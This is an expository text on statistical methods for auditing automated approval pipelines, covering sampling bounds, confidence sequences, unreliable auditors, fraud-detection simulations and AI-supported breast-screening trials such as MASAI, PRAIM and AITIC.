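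Monthly audits are much better at catching large failures than small changes in the error rate. Suppose the office raises an alarm whenever a month's sample of 160 files contains three or more errors. At the usual error rate of 0.5%, this happens in about 5% of months. If the rate doubles to 1%, it happens in only 22% of months. But if a software update breaks the filter and the rate jumps to 5%, there is a 99% chance of an alarm in the first full month. An audit of this size is a reasonable way to detect a serious failure, but an office should not use it to judge whether this year's model is slightly better than last year's.

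### Auditing some files more heavily than others

Auditors can find more errors by sampling more heavily where errors are likely. In *stratified sampling*, the office divides the tier into groups and draws a separate random sample from each. Suppose again that 1,000 of the 8,000 files contain 40 of the 80 false approvals. If the auditors draw 80 files from this risky group and 80 from the other 7,000, they will find 3.7 errors a month on average, compared with 1.6 from a plain random sample of 160.

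Because the sample over-represents risky files, the office has to weight each audited file by one divided by its chance of selection. A file from the risky group had an 80 in 1,000 chance, so it stands for 12.5 files, and a file from the other group stands for 87.5. The 3.2 errors expected in the risky sample and the 0.46 expected in the other sample each count as 40 after weighting, which gives the correct total of 80. Dividing the 3.7 expected errors by the 160 audited files without weighting would give an error rate of 2.3%, which is too high.

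*Governance by Evidence* (2025) weights an audit in this way. An AI pipeline had labelled 19,405 publications, and a reviewer checked a sample of 1,000 without seeing the labels. The weights then scaled the results up to the whole collection. The audit reduced one of the pipeline's main counts to about 42% of its original figure.

Stratifying doesn't always make the estimate more precise. In the example above, the estimated total has a standard error of about 63 false approvals with or without it. The best split, about 43 audits in the risky group and 117 in the other, reduces the standard error only to 57. The main benefit of stratifying is that engineers get more than twice as many errors to learn from.

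Splitting the audit sample between groups can even make the guaranteed bound worse. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari calculate a bound for each group, weight the bounds by group size and add them up, dividing the permitted 5% chance of a wrong bound among the groups. With 80 clean audits in each of two groups, the overall bound is 4.5%, compared with 1.9% for 160 clean audits drawn from the whole tier. The method is cautious because it allows for both groups' error rates being at their upper bounds at once.

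Financial auditors often weight their samples by monetary value instead. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) study audits that estimate what share of a company's recorded money is misstated. One of their sampling rules selects transactions with probability proportional to their value, so a payment of 10,000 is ten times as likely to be selected as one of 1,000. In their simulations, this rule did better than uniform sampling in all four set-ups, by the widest margin when a few large transactions held most of the money. It suits an insurer that mainly fears large losses, but would be a poor choice for an office that renews prescriptions, because a drug's price is a poor guide to the danger of a mistake.

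These weights depend on every file having a known chance of selection above zero. If the office audits only files near the threshold, no weight can make them represent the rest, and the confident errors described in the previous section will stay hidden. Very small chances also make the estimate unstable. If a file with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection turns out to be wrong, it counts as 1,000 errors, so a single discovery can dominate the estimate. It is sensible to keep part of the budget for a plain random sample of the whole tier. Reserving 80 of the 160 audits for this sample raises its clean-sample bound considerably, to 3.7%, but auditors can then use the other 80 wherever they suspect problems.

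### Errors too rare and severe to sample

Suppose one automatic approval in 8,000 would kill a patient. A 2% audit has a 2% chance of including the fatal file, and even then it would come too late to save the patient. On average, the office would make about fifty such mistakes before an auditor opened one. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires almost 30,000 audits that find no such error, which would take more than 15 years at 160 a month.

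Offices therefore need to deal with such errors before approval, for instance with fixed rules that keep the most dangerous drugs out of the low-risk tier. They can also collect outside reports of harm, since a hospital may see the consequences of an error in a case that no auditor opened.

An office can also test the filter on cases it should stop. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari work out the statistics for a test in which staff take a random sample of known cases that should be stopped and produce altered versions of each, for example with spelling mistakes, different wording or scanning errors. A case counts as a failure if any version gets past the filter. If 300 cases produce no failures, the failure rate is below 1.2% with 97.5% confidence. This result covers only the kinds of alteration that staff thought of. The test also requires many dangerous cases, which an office may have to create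 by hand, and the statistical guarantee doesn't cover invented cases.

### Checking the results every month

A 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong each time an office calculates one. With a fresh sample every month, the chance of at least one wrong bound in a year can reach 46%. Offices may also be tempted to keep auditing until the figures look good, which makes them more likely to stop on a lucky streak.

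A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one after each audit, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the office can check the results and stop at any time. *RiLACS* (2021) applies confidence sequences to election audits, in which officials can keep drawing ballots for extra assurance without raising the risk of confirming a wrong result. Shekhar and colleagues extend the method to transactions of unequal value and to sampling plans that change as results come in.

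Their method works like a series of bets. To test whether the error rate could be 2%, the auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets against that rate on each file. The bets must be fair, meaning that if the rate really is 2%, the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average. In that case, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. If it reaches 20, the auditor can reject the 2% rate. Repeating the test for every possible rate leaves an interval of rates that the auditor has not yet rejected.

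A simple bet for the running example multiplies the stake by 1.0153 after each correct file and divides it by 4 after each error. The bet is fair at an error rate of exactly 2% and loses money on average at any higher rate. If every file is correct, the stake reaches 20 times its starting value after 198 files, whereas a sample of fixed size needs 149. The 49 extra audits allow the auditors to check the result at any time. If they find one error along the way, they need 290 files in all, whereas the same error would fail the fixed-size test, which requires 149 clean files.

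Deng handles repeated looks by dividing the permitted chance of error among the periods in advance. Each period's share is inversely proportional to the square of its number, so the second period gets a quarter of the first period's share and the third gets a ninth. Each share is then split among the candidate thresholds and between automatic approval and automatic blocking. With ten candidate thresholds for approval and a total error chance of 5%, certifying an error rate below 1% takes 646 clean audits in the first period and 1,141 in the twelfth, before any allowance for the age of the evidence. A single look at a single threshold would take 299 clean audits.

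Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a more efficient way to compare thresholds when the office has set its target in advance. The office tests the most cautious threshold first, then the next, and stops at the first one that fails. Each test can use the full 5%. The method works because widening the tier can only add false approvals, so if one threshold lets through too many, every looser one does too. This holds when the target is false approvals as a share of all applications, but it can fail when the target is the error rate within the tier, because adding a group of safe files can lower that rate.

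### Using the model's predictions to sharpen the estimate

The office has a risk score for every file and an audit result for only a few. Several recent methods combine the two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), which deals with language models that grade other models' answers, gives the formula for one of them, PPI++:

estimate = audited error rate + λ × (average prediction for all files − average prediction for audited files).

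Suppose auditors find two errors in 160 files, a rate of 1.25%. The model's average predicted error rate is 1.3% for those files and 1.0% for the whole tier. The sample is therefore slightly riskier than the tier, and with λ = 1 the estimate falls by the difference, to 0.95%. The office chooses λ so that the estimate varies as little as possible from sample to sample. If the predictions are uninformative, λ should be close to zero, which leaves the estimate close to the audited rate.

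Shekhar and colleagues build a similar adjustment into their confidence sequences. It doesn't require a guarantee that the model's scores are close to the truth. In their simulations, it saved many audits when the scores were strongly correlated with actual errors, but few when they weren't. They also consider using the scores to decide which transactions to audit, which is more efficient but does require that guarantee.

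For auto-approved files, the saving is likely to be small, because the software has already sent the files it rated as risky to reviewers, and the errors that remain are mostly ones it failed to predict. With the best λ, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between predictions and errors. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of the variance, but a correlation of 0.3 removes only 9%.

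### Auditors who miss errors

The calculations so far assume that auditors recognise every false approval they review. If they catch only half, a tier with a 1% error rate appears to have a rate of 0.5%, and they will report a clean sample in 45% of months, compared with 20% for perfect auditors.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct the upper bound by dividing it by the lowest catch rate that the auditors could plausibly have. If that rate is 50%, the 1.9% bound becomes 3.7%, or nearly 300 false approvals among 8,000 files, and ruling out a 1% error rate takes 598 clean audits instead of 299. The bound still holds if auditors sometimes call a correct approval wrong, because false alarms can only raise it.

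The catch rate is hard to measure. An office could slip 20 files with known errors into the audit queue and count how many the auditors notice. If they notice 10, the best estimate of the catch rate is 50%, but the 95% lower bound is only about 30%. Dividing the 1.9% bound by this lower bound raises it to 6.1%, and confidence in the combined result falls to 90% because either bound could be wrong. An office that tests its auditors on only a few files will therefore learn little about its error rate.

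Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, provide some evidence on human catch rates from a chat system that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Two people independently checked 80 test conversations for defects. One flagged 15 conversations and the other 9, with 8 in common. In 7 of the 8 disagreements, one person had found a genuine defect that the other had missed. The person who flagged 9 therefore caught at most 60% of the defects that the pair found between them, and both may have missed others. The sample is small, but a catch rate of 50% is clearly not a far-fetched assumption. (Why auditors miss errors is a matter for the experiments on reviewers.)

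Automated auditors can be far worse. In a batch of 100 conversations with the same chat system, the built-in automatic check reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. This was partly because the check's pass-or-fail signal responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. In a set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check had written a note about a suspected bug in 125, but those notes did not affect the signal. A larger sample would not have helped, because the catch rate was close to zero. An office that uses software for its audits needs to test the whole process, from the error in the file to the result managers see.

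### Estimating the true rate from an unreliable audit

When auditors both miss errors and raise false alarms, the standard tool is a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two ways in which a file can get flagged. Let *s* be the catch rate, and let *specificity* be the share of correct approvals that auditors leave alone. The share of files they flag is then

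flagged share = *s* × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate),

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (*s* + specificity − 1).

Zhang and colleagues use this to show how many defects an insensitive check can miss. If a check flags 10% of conversations, catches about a fifth of the defects and has a specificity between 95% and 100%, the true defect rate is between 29% and 56%.

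In a tier where errors are rare, the specificity matters most. Suppose the true error rate is 1%, the catch rate is 50% and the specificity is 99%. Auditors will flag 1.49% of files, and two thirds of those flags will be false alarms. With the right specificity, the formula returns the true rate of 1%. If the office assumes its auditors never raise false alarms, it will get 3%. If it assumes a specificity of 98%, it will get an impossible rate of −1.1%.

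*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a checker whose specificity on one data set was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a specificity of 96.8% on 94 examples, and set any corrected estimate to zero when the flagged share was below 3.2%, which is three times the error rate in the running example. The paper also notes that the correction assumes the same catch rate and specificity for every item. Auditors of real files probably find some errors much easier to spot than others.

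The correction also becomes unstable when the checker is weak because, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains, the denominator is then small. With a catch rate of 50% and a specificity of 60%, the denominator is 0.1, so any sampling error in the flagged share grows tenfold. When auditors flag nothing, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the true rate. An office with a clean audit should instead use the upper bound divided by the catch rate.

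### Having an expert recheck part of the audit

Many organisations ask a senior person to settle difficult audit cases. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, present a method for combining three sources of evidence. Software scores every file, ordinary auditors, usually two, judge a random sample, and an expert judges a random part of that sample. The method treats the expert's verdict as correct.

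Each file gets an estimated error value with up to three parts:

*g* + (*m* − *g*)/π + (*a* − *m*)/(π × ρ).

Here *g* is the error probability predicted from the software's score and other facts about the file. If auditors checked the file, *m* is the prediction updated with their judgments, and π is the file's chance of being audited. If the expert also checked it, *a* is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the file's chance of going to the expert once audited. Files without an audit have only the first part, and files without an expert's verdict have only the first two. The average over all files is the estimated error rate. Poor predictions make this estimate less precise but don't bias it, because the expert's verdicts correct them.

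The chances π and ρ must be known and above zero for every file. It makes sense to send the expert most of the files on which the auditors disagree, but the expert must also see some on which they agree, because otherwise nobody will find the errors that both auditors missed.

Chew and Williams tested the new method on simulated data with 50,000 cases, auditing 10% of them. In the scenario they call realistic, the expert rechecked a quarter of the audited cases. Treating the auditors' labels as correct produced 95% intervals that contained the true overall rate only 57% of the time, compared with 95% for the new method. Intervals based on the expert's verdicts alone were just as reliable, but the new method's typical error was about 12% smaller. With weak software, unreliable auditors and fewer expert checks, this reduction shrank to about 1%.

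In these simulations, about 43% of cases were positive, so they are weak evidence about a tier where 1% of files are wrong. In the running example, the expert would recheck 40 of the 160 audited files. At a 2% audit rate, each error that both auditors missed and the expert found would add about 200 to the estimated number of false approvals. In most months the expert would find no such error. If the office chose the files to recheck purely at random, it would need to pool at least a year of results, about 480 rechecked files, to have about five genuine errors.

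## Tests of whole pipelines: recorded payments and breast screening

To test a whole pipeline, an organisation has to compare its decisions with the true outcomes, and it never learns many of those outcomes. If a bank approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder will probably complain. If it blocks an honest payment, its records may never show that the payment was honest. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in 2017 about this problem, called *selective labels*, in which an organisation learns the true outcome only for cases it handled in one way. A bank that tests a new model on its old records is mostly testing it on payments that the old model approved, and has little evidence about the payments that the old model blocked.

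Outcomes also arrive late, often by weeks for fraud and sometimes by two years for a cancer that a radiologist missed. Random audits address selective labels among auto-approved cases, because every such case has a known chance of selection, but audit results still arrive days or weeks after the decisions they describe.

### Why old audits cannot guarantee today's error rate

Deng proves this by comparing two possible worlds that both match everything a bank knows on a given morning: all the payments and scores so far, which payments it audited, and every audit result that has come in. Every payment the system approves today is honest in the first world and fraudulent in the second. The bank makes the same decisions in both because it has the same information. Its error rate is 0% in the first and 100% in the second, so no guarantee below 100% can hold in both.

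The second world is far-fetched, but milder versions aren't. A gang might discover overnight which payments are approved without human review. Auditing more of last month's payments wouldn't reveal this, and the scores may not change if the gang imitates honest customers.

The bank therefore has to assume something about how fast the error rate can change. In Deng's scheme it names a number *L*, the most that the rate could rise per day (or per hour or month), before anyone looks at the audit errors. It may automate a group of payments only if

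upper bound from the audits + *L* × average age of the audited cases ≤ ceiling.

Suppose the ceiling is 2%, the evidence is 15 days old on average and *L* is 0.01 percentage points a day. The allowance for age is then 0.15 points, so the audits have to show an error rate below 1.85%. If the assumption holds and the audits are random, the bank can set a limit, such as 5%, on the chance that the scheme ever automates a group whose true error rate is over its ceiling.

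If results take *d* days and the bank pools *W* days of audits, the average age of those audits is *d* + (*W* − 1)/2 days. With a three-day delay and 25 days of audits, the average is 15 days. A longer window includes more audits, but they are older on average. The bank also has to fix the window in advance, since otherwise it could choose a period when the results happened to be good.

The allowance can greatly increase the number of audits needed. Certifying a ceiling of 1% in a single test takes 299 clean audits if the allowance is zero, and 598 if it uses up half the ceiling. If it uses up the whole ceiling, no number of audits is enough.

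### Results on three sets of transactions

Deng tested the scheme on three public data sets in which each transaction has a label for fraud. IEEE-CIS contains online payments, ULB two days of European card transactions, and Elliptic++ bitcoin transactions. Deng trained a model of 50 decision trees on the earliest part of each set, took the candidate thresholds from the next part, and ran the scheme on the last part. During this run the program hid the labels, but it drew a random share of transactions as "audits" and revealed their labels three periods later. A period was a day for IEEE-CIS, an hour for ULB and one of the data set's time steps for Elliptic++.

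| | IEEE-CIS | ULB | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions in the test | 334,125 | 140,021 | 13,123 |
| Share that were fraudulent | 3.7% | 0.15% | 6.3% |
| Ceiling on fraud among automatic approvals | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| Audit rate | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Automated | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| Needed human work | 24.1% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Actual fraud among automatic approvals | 1.4% | 0.013% | 1.9% |

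The automated share and the human share add up to more than 100% because auditors also review some of the automated cases. On Elliptic++, analysts decided 18.7% of transactions, and auditing the automated ones added work equal to another 24.4%, so more than half of the human work was auditing.

The automated shares are high partly because the ceilings are loose. On IEEE-CIS, approving every payment would have given a fraud rate of 3.7%, so the 2% ceiling is just over half that rate. About a third of the fraud in the test went through automatically. The chosen policy allows this, but readers are unlikely to infer it from the figure "84.4% automated".

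Some of the results also depended on which transactions were randomly chosen for audit. Across ten random draws, the automated share on ULB ranged from about 33% to 96%. Fraud was so rare there, and the ceiling so strict, that a few errors in the sample could stop automation. Workload also varied by hour. In at least one hour in twenty, people would have had to review every ULB transaction. A team with enough analysts to review half the transactions would have fallen short in 41% of hours, although the average workload was only 46% of transactions.

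The scheme is not always worth the extra human work. Deng compared it with a simpler policy that sets the threshold once, from audits in the development period. On ULB, the simpler policy automated 88.6% of transactions with 29.1% human work, and its error rate was 0.018%, far under the ceiling. Collecting fresh evidence added 17 percentage points of human work and prevented nothing that mattered, although a bank couldn't have known that in advance.

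A poor model makes the scheme automate fewer decisions rather than making it dangerous. When logistic regression, a simpler method, replaced the decision trees, the automated shares fell to 35.6%, 52.7% and 36.4%. The ceiling limits the number of errors, not the amount of money involved. On ULB, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved transactions.

### The audit rate with the least work

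Deng found that, with a three-day delay on IEEE-CIS, total human work was lowest at an audit rate of 10%. These figures come from a separate set of runs, so the 10% result differs slightly from the one above. The total is the number of payments that analysts decide plus the number of audits of payments that the system decided. The split in the table follows from the totals and the audit rates.

| Audit rate | Total human work | Decided by analysts | Audits of automated payments |
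|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 23.2% | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 29.5% | 11.9% | 17.6% |
| 30% | 37.6% | 10.9% | 26.7% |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% adds 4.7 points of auditing, but the extra evidence lets the system take over another 8.5 points of payments from the analysts. Raising it to 20% adds a further 9.1 points of auditing, and the system takes over only 2.8 points more. By then there is already enough evidence about most of the payments that are safe to automate, and further audits mainly confirm that evidence.

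The best rate is probably between 5% and 20%, since those are the nearest rates Deng tried. It varies between data sets. With no delay, 20% was best for both ULB and Elliptic++. An office with few cases needs a higher rate to collect the same number of audits.

Delays in audit results make automation harder to justify. With 10% of ULB transactions audited, the system had enough evidence to automate some decisions about 25% of the time when results were immediate, but only 3% of the time when they took seven hours. For IEEE-CIS, a three-day delay is reasonable if an analyst can settle a case by investigating it, but much too short if the bank has to wait for the customer to dispute the charge.

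### One day's decision record

For each period, the scheme records what it automated and why. Deng prints the record for the first test day on IEEE-CIS. The bank had 6,643 audit results, on average 15.2 days old, for payments with a score of 0.0373 or lower. Of those payments, 85 (1.28%) were fraudulent.

The upper bound on the error rate was 1.906%, just under the ceiling of 2%. An ordinary 95% bound on the same audits would be about 1.5%. The bound is higher here because the scheme splits the permitted 5% chance of error among all its tests. With 40 candidate thresholds for approval and 40 for blocking, this test's share is about 1 in 2,600.

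The system therefore approved 2,777 of the day's 3,267 payments and sent 490 to analysts. It blocked none automatically, because it lacked the evidence to do so. Auditors sampled 308 of the approved payments, so people reviewed 798 payments in all, or 24.4% of the day's total. The full data show that 41 of the 2,777 approvals, or 1.48%, were fraudulent, a figure a real bank wouldn't have had when it made the decision.

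The threshold passed by 0.094 points, and only because the allowance for age was zero. Over 15.2 days, that margin would cover a rise of 0.006 points a day, but the smallest nonzero allowance Deng tested was 0.01 points a day. With that allowance, the threshold would have failed and the bank would have had to use a lower one. By most offices' standards, 6,643 audits is also a lot of evidence. The office in the running example, with 160 audits a month, would need about three and a half years to collect that many.

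### If the fraud rate can change

All the automated shares so far are for a fraud rate that never changes. The next table allows the rate to change. It gives *L* as a percentage of the ceiling, so an *L* of 1% on IEEE-CIS means that the fraud rate among approved payments could rise by 0.02 percentage points a day.

| *L* per period, as a share of the ceiling | IEEE-CIS | ULB | Elliptic++ |
|---|---|---|---|
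| 0% | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% |
| 0.5% | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.9% |
| 1% | 53.0% | 40.5% | 73.8% |
| 2.5% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% |
| 5% | 0% | 0.3% | 26.9% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On IEEE-CIS, allowing for a rise of 0.05 points a day removes nearly all automation. So the choice of *L* matters more than almost anything else in the scheme, and the data are little help in choosing it. Deng tried to estimate from the development audits how fast error rates had changed in the past. The audits were so sparse that the resulting limits were 8 to 16 times the ceiling, which would rule out any automation.

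Guessing *L* too low is dangerous because the bank may approve automation when the error rate is over the ceiling. In a simulation where the true rate was slightly over the ceiling, a bank wrongly approved automation at most 4% of the time with the correct *L*, but up to 61% with *L* at half its true value and almost 100% with *L* at zero. Guessing too high is safe but nearly useless. With *L* at one and a half times its true value, the scheme approved automation in only 1.2% of the cases where it would have been safe, compared with 29.5% with the correct *L*.

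I'd read these results as support for the structure of the scheme more than for its percentages.

### The stress test that failed

Deng also wrote down a prediction before looking at a fourth data set, BAF, which contains synthetic applications for bank accounts. Deng predicted that automation would shrink as *L* grew and stop once *L* reached 10% of the ceiling per month. But in all ten runs, the system was still automating 99.2% of applications at that point.

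The evidence on BAF was one month old, so an *L* of 10% a month used up only a tenth of the ceiling. On IEEE-CIS the evidence was about 15 days old, so an *L* of 10% a day used up more than the entire ceiling. BAF was also an easy test, because only 1.3% of the applications in the test months were fraudulent and the bank could have accepted them all and stayed under the 2% ceiling. An office can't take a safe value of *L* from someone else's system, because the effect of *L* depends on how old the office's own evidence is.

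The audits in all four data sets were simulated. The program audited a transaction by revealing its label, which assumes a catch rate of 100%. The simulations did not include analysts working under time pressure or getting used to the system's answers, or fraudsters noticing what was getting through. Elliptic++ also leaves out unlabelled transactions. Recorded data are good for comparing thresholds and audit rates because researchers can run the same payments through every version of a policy, but the data can't show how people would have behaved under a policy that was never in force.

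### Breast screening: the same routing with real reviewers

Breast screening programmes have tested risk-based routing on real patients and reviewers. In most European programmes, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts. If either finds something suspicious, colleagues discuss it and may *recall* the woman for more tests. Clearing a woman corresponds to an approval, and clearing a woman who has cancer corresponds to a false approval. Recalling a healthy woman resembles a false refusal, though further tests usually correct the error. According to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal images.

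Selective labels arise here too, because only recalled women have biopsies. If AI flags an old image that both radiologists cleared, the woman had none of the tests that would show whether the AI was right. Evidence about cleared women comes mostly from *interval cancers*, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years if the woman had no more rounds.

### MASAI: one reader instead of two

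The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe how the software, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Every image still had at least one human reader, so the trial tested a move from two reviewers to one, not automatic approval.

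The radiologists saw the score from the start, in their list of cases and on the screen with the image. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were to turn these marks on only after reading the image themselves. They were instructed to recall women in roughly the top 1% of scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Hernström and colleagues call this deliberate influence on readers a "beneficial bias", because readers should raise fewer false alarms among low scores, where they know cancer is rare, and miss fewer cancers among high scores, where they know it is common.

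Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI-supported group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the other group (5.0 per 1,000). The recall rate was slightly higher in the AI-supported group, at 2.1% compared with 1.9%, but the difference could be due to chance. The number of false alarms was almost the same, at 772 and 765. The AI-supported group required 44% fewer readings, 61,248 compared with 109,692. The reduction in hours may be smaller, because a radiologist reading alone may take longer over each image.

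The radiologists clearly didn't just follow the software. They recalled only 39% of the women in the top 1%, in spite of their instructions.

Interval cancers are a better test of whether single reading is safe than the number of cancers detected, because the software might help with high-risk images while lone readers miss more cancers in low-risk ones. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 and 93 cancers. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. The result was compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening narrowly met this standard. The range is wide even with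 more than 100,000 women because interval cancers are so rare.

Screening found 80.5% of known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the drop in interval cancers should have been much closer to 76. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round. Others may never have harmed the patient, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis and led to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer, which is reassuring. But Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

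MASAI also changed the number of readers, the score on the screen, the marks and the instructions for the top 1% at the same time. It is good evidence that this package worked at these thresholds, but it can't show which part was responsible for the result, or what would happen with single reading but no score.

### PRAIM: when reviewers choose which cases get AI

A larger German study, PRAIM, shows the problems that can arise without random assignment. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women followed at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each decided, image by image, whether to use a viewer with AI. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of them did. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

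The viewer tagged the safest examinations, about 57% of the total, as "normal", and radiologists saw this tag in their list before they opened the image. For the most suspicious 1.5%, a "safety net" alert appeared only if the radiologist had read the image and judged it to be normal. The radiologist could then change their mind or reject the alert.

Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read the images tagged "normal" and then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because the AI viewer lacked some useful functions. That left more cancers in the group without AI, so the researchers had to change their analysis. They estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given its tag and its pair of readers, and gave the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with AI as without it.

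After this adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%. Recalls were 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. Before the adjustment, recalls had been higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4, so the finding that AI didn't increase recalls depends on the statistical model. Eisemann and colleagues checked the model in several ways, including a test with a pretend intervention, which showed almost no effect, as it should. I'm less convinced by the recall result, but I find the detection result fairly convincing because it held up in all these checks and agrees with MASAI.

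Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts from the safety net and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Counts of how often reviewers accept a correction are rare. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct, because most of the women involved had no further tests.

The "normal" tag raises the opposite concern, that radiologists will read less carefully. Among examinations with this tag, they found 20 cancers in the AI group (1.3 per 10,000) and 25 in the group without AI (2.3 per 10,000). The difference could be due to automation bias, to chance, since the numbers are small, or to how the radiologists chose their images. Radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these examinations for discussion, so those using AI weren't simply accepting the tag. They did read these examinations faster, in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for images without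 a tag or an alert.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged "normal". Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15% lower, and the radiologists would have had 57% less to read. Like Deng's calculation, this one uses recorded data and has the same weakness. It assumes that radiologists would read the remaining images just as they did when most of the images they read were normal.

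### AITIC: low-risk images that no one needed to read

AITIC, a trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, comes closest of these studies to auto-approval. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports the results, which Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. Under the AI strategy, examinations that Transpara rated low-risk counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

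However, humans did read the low-risk images. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, reports in *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* that the trial evaluated every examination under both strategies, so each one also had an ordinary double reading. This protected the women and partly solved the problem of selective labels, because the researchers could see which cancers the ordinary readers found among images that the AI strategy would have left unread. Cancers that both strategies missed will show up only later, if at all.

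The AI strategy cut the reading work by 63.6%. It found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under double reading, but it also recalled 5.5% of women for more tests instead of 4.8%. That was about seven more women recalled for every extra cancer found. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, a kind of three-dimensional mammogram, detection and recalls stayed about the same.

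| | MASAI | PRAIM | AITIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Random assignment of women | Radiologists chose when to use AI | Every examination assessed both ways |
| Human readers for low-risk images | One | Two | None under the AI strategy, two in practice |
| What readers saw first | Risk score | "Normal" tag, if any | AI support on higher-risk images |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with AI and without | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 (adjusted) | 7.3 and 6.3 |
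| Recalls, with AI and without | 2.1% and 1.9% | 3.7% and 3.8% (adjusted) | 5.5% and 4.8% |
| Change in number of readings | −44% | None | −64% |

AITIC is good evidence about how well the software sorts images, but weaker evidence about a programme in which radiologists read only the suspicious third. They might recall more women or tire sooner. The programme would also need audits, because no second reading would catch a fault in the software.

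### Whether to show reviewers the score

In MASAI, the readers saw the AI's score, and cancer detection rose by 29%. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, did not show readers the score. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the AI there as an independent extra reader. If its score was high enough, the case went to a discussion even when both radiologists had cleared it. Eisemann and colleagues report that AI plus one radiologist in that study found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

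These trials can't establish whether showing readers the score is better, because none of them randomly assigned readers to see it or not, with everything else equal. (Laboratory studies have, and the next section covers them.) Hernström and colleagues suggest that the way MASAI built AI into the reading may explain its larger gain, but they also mention the difference in software. Most of these systems were also right far more often than chance about which images were dangerous, so leaning towards the score helped on average. That average is weak evidence of what a reader does with an image whose score is wrong.

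Overruling the AI also carries a risk. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used the records of 50,000 women from two British centres, with AI in place of the second radiologist. Cases where the AI and the first reader disagreed needed an arbiter, so 22 readers judged 8,732 such cases in a separate study. These arbiters removed many of the AI's false alarms, but they also dismissed some images that the AI had correctly flagged, and the cancer appeared before or at the next screening round. Such a study is a sensible way to supply the human decisions that the records lack, though the arbiters knew that no patient depended on their answers.

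### Moving a threshold to a new place

A threshold that works on old images may behave differently on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first tested Google's system on 115,973 recorded mammograms from five British screening services. The AI detected 54% of cancers and the first human reader detected 44%, but the AI raised slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran the system live at 12 sites, on 9,266 cases, without letting it affect any patient's care. The new images differed enough from the old ones that the threshold needed resetting.

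MASAI had a milder version of this problem. Its software was supposed to put about a tenth of examinations in the highest group but put only 7.2% there, so fewer women than planned had a second reader. Running a system silently for a few weeks would reveal a shift like this with little effort, because an office can count the cases in each tier without knowing their true outcomes. It wouldn't reveal a change in the error rate within a tier.

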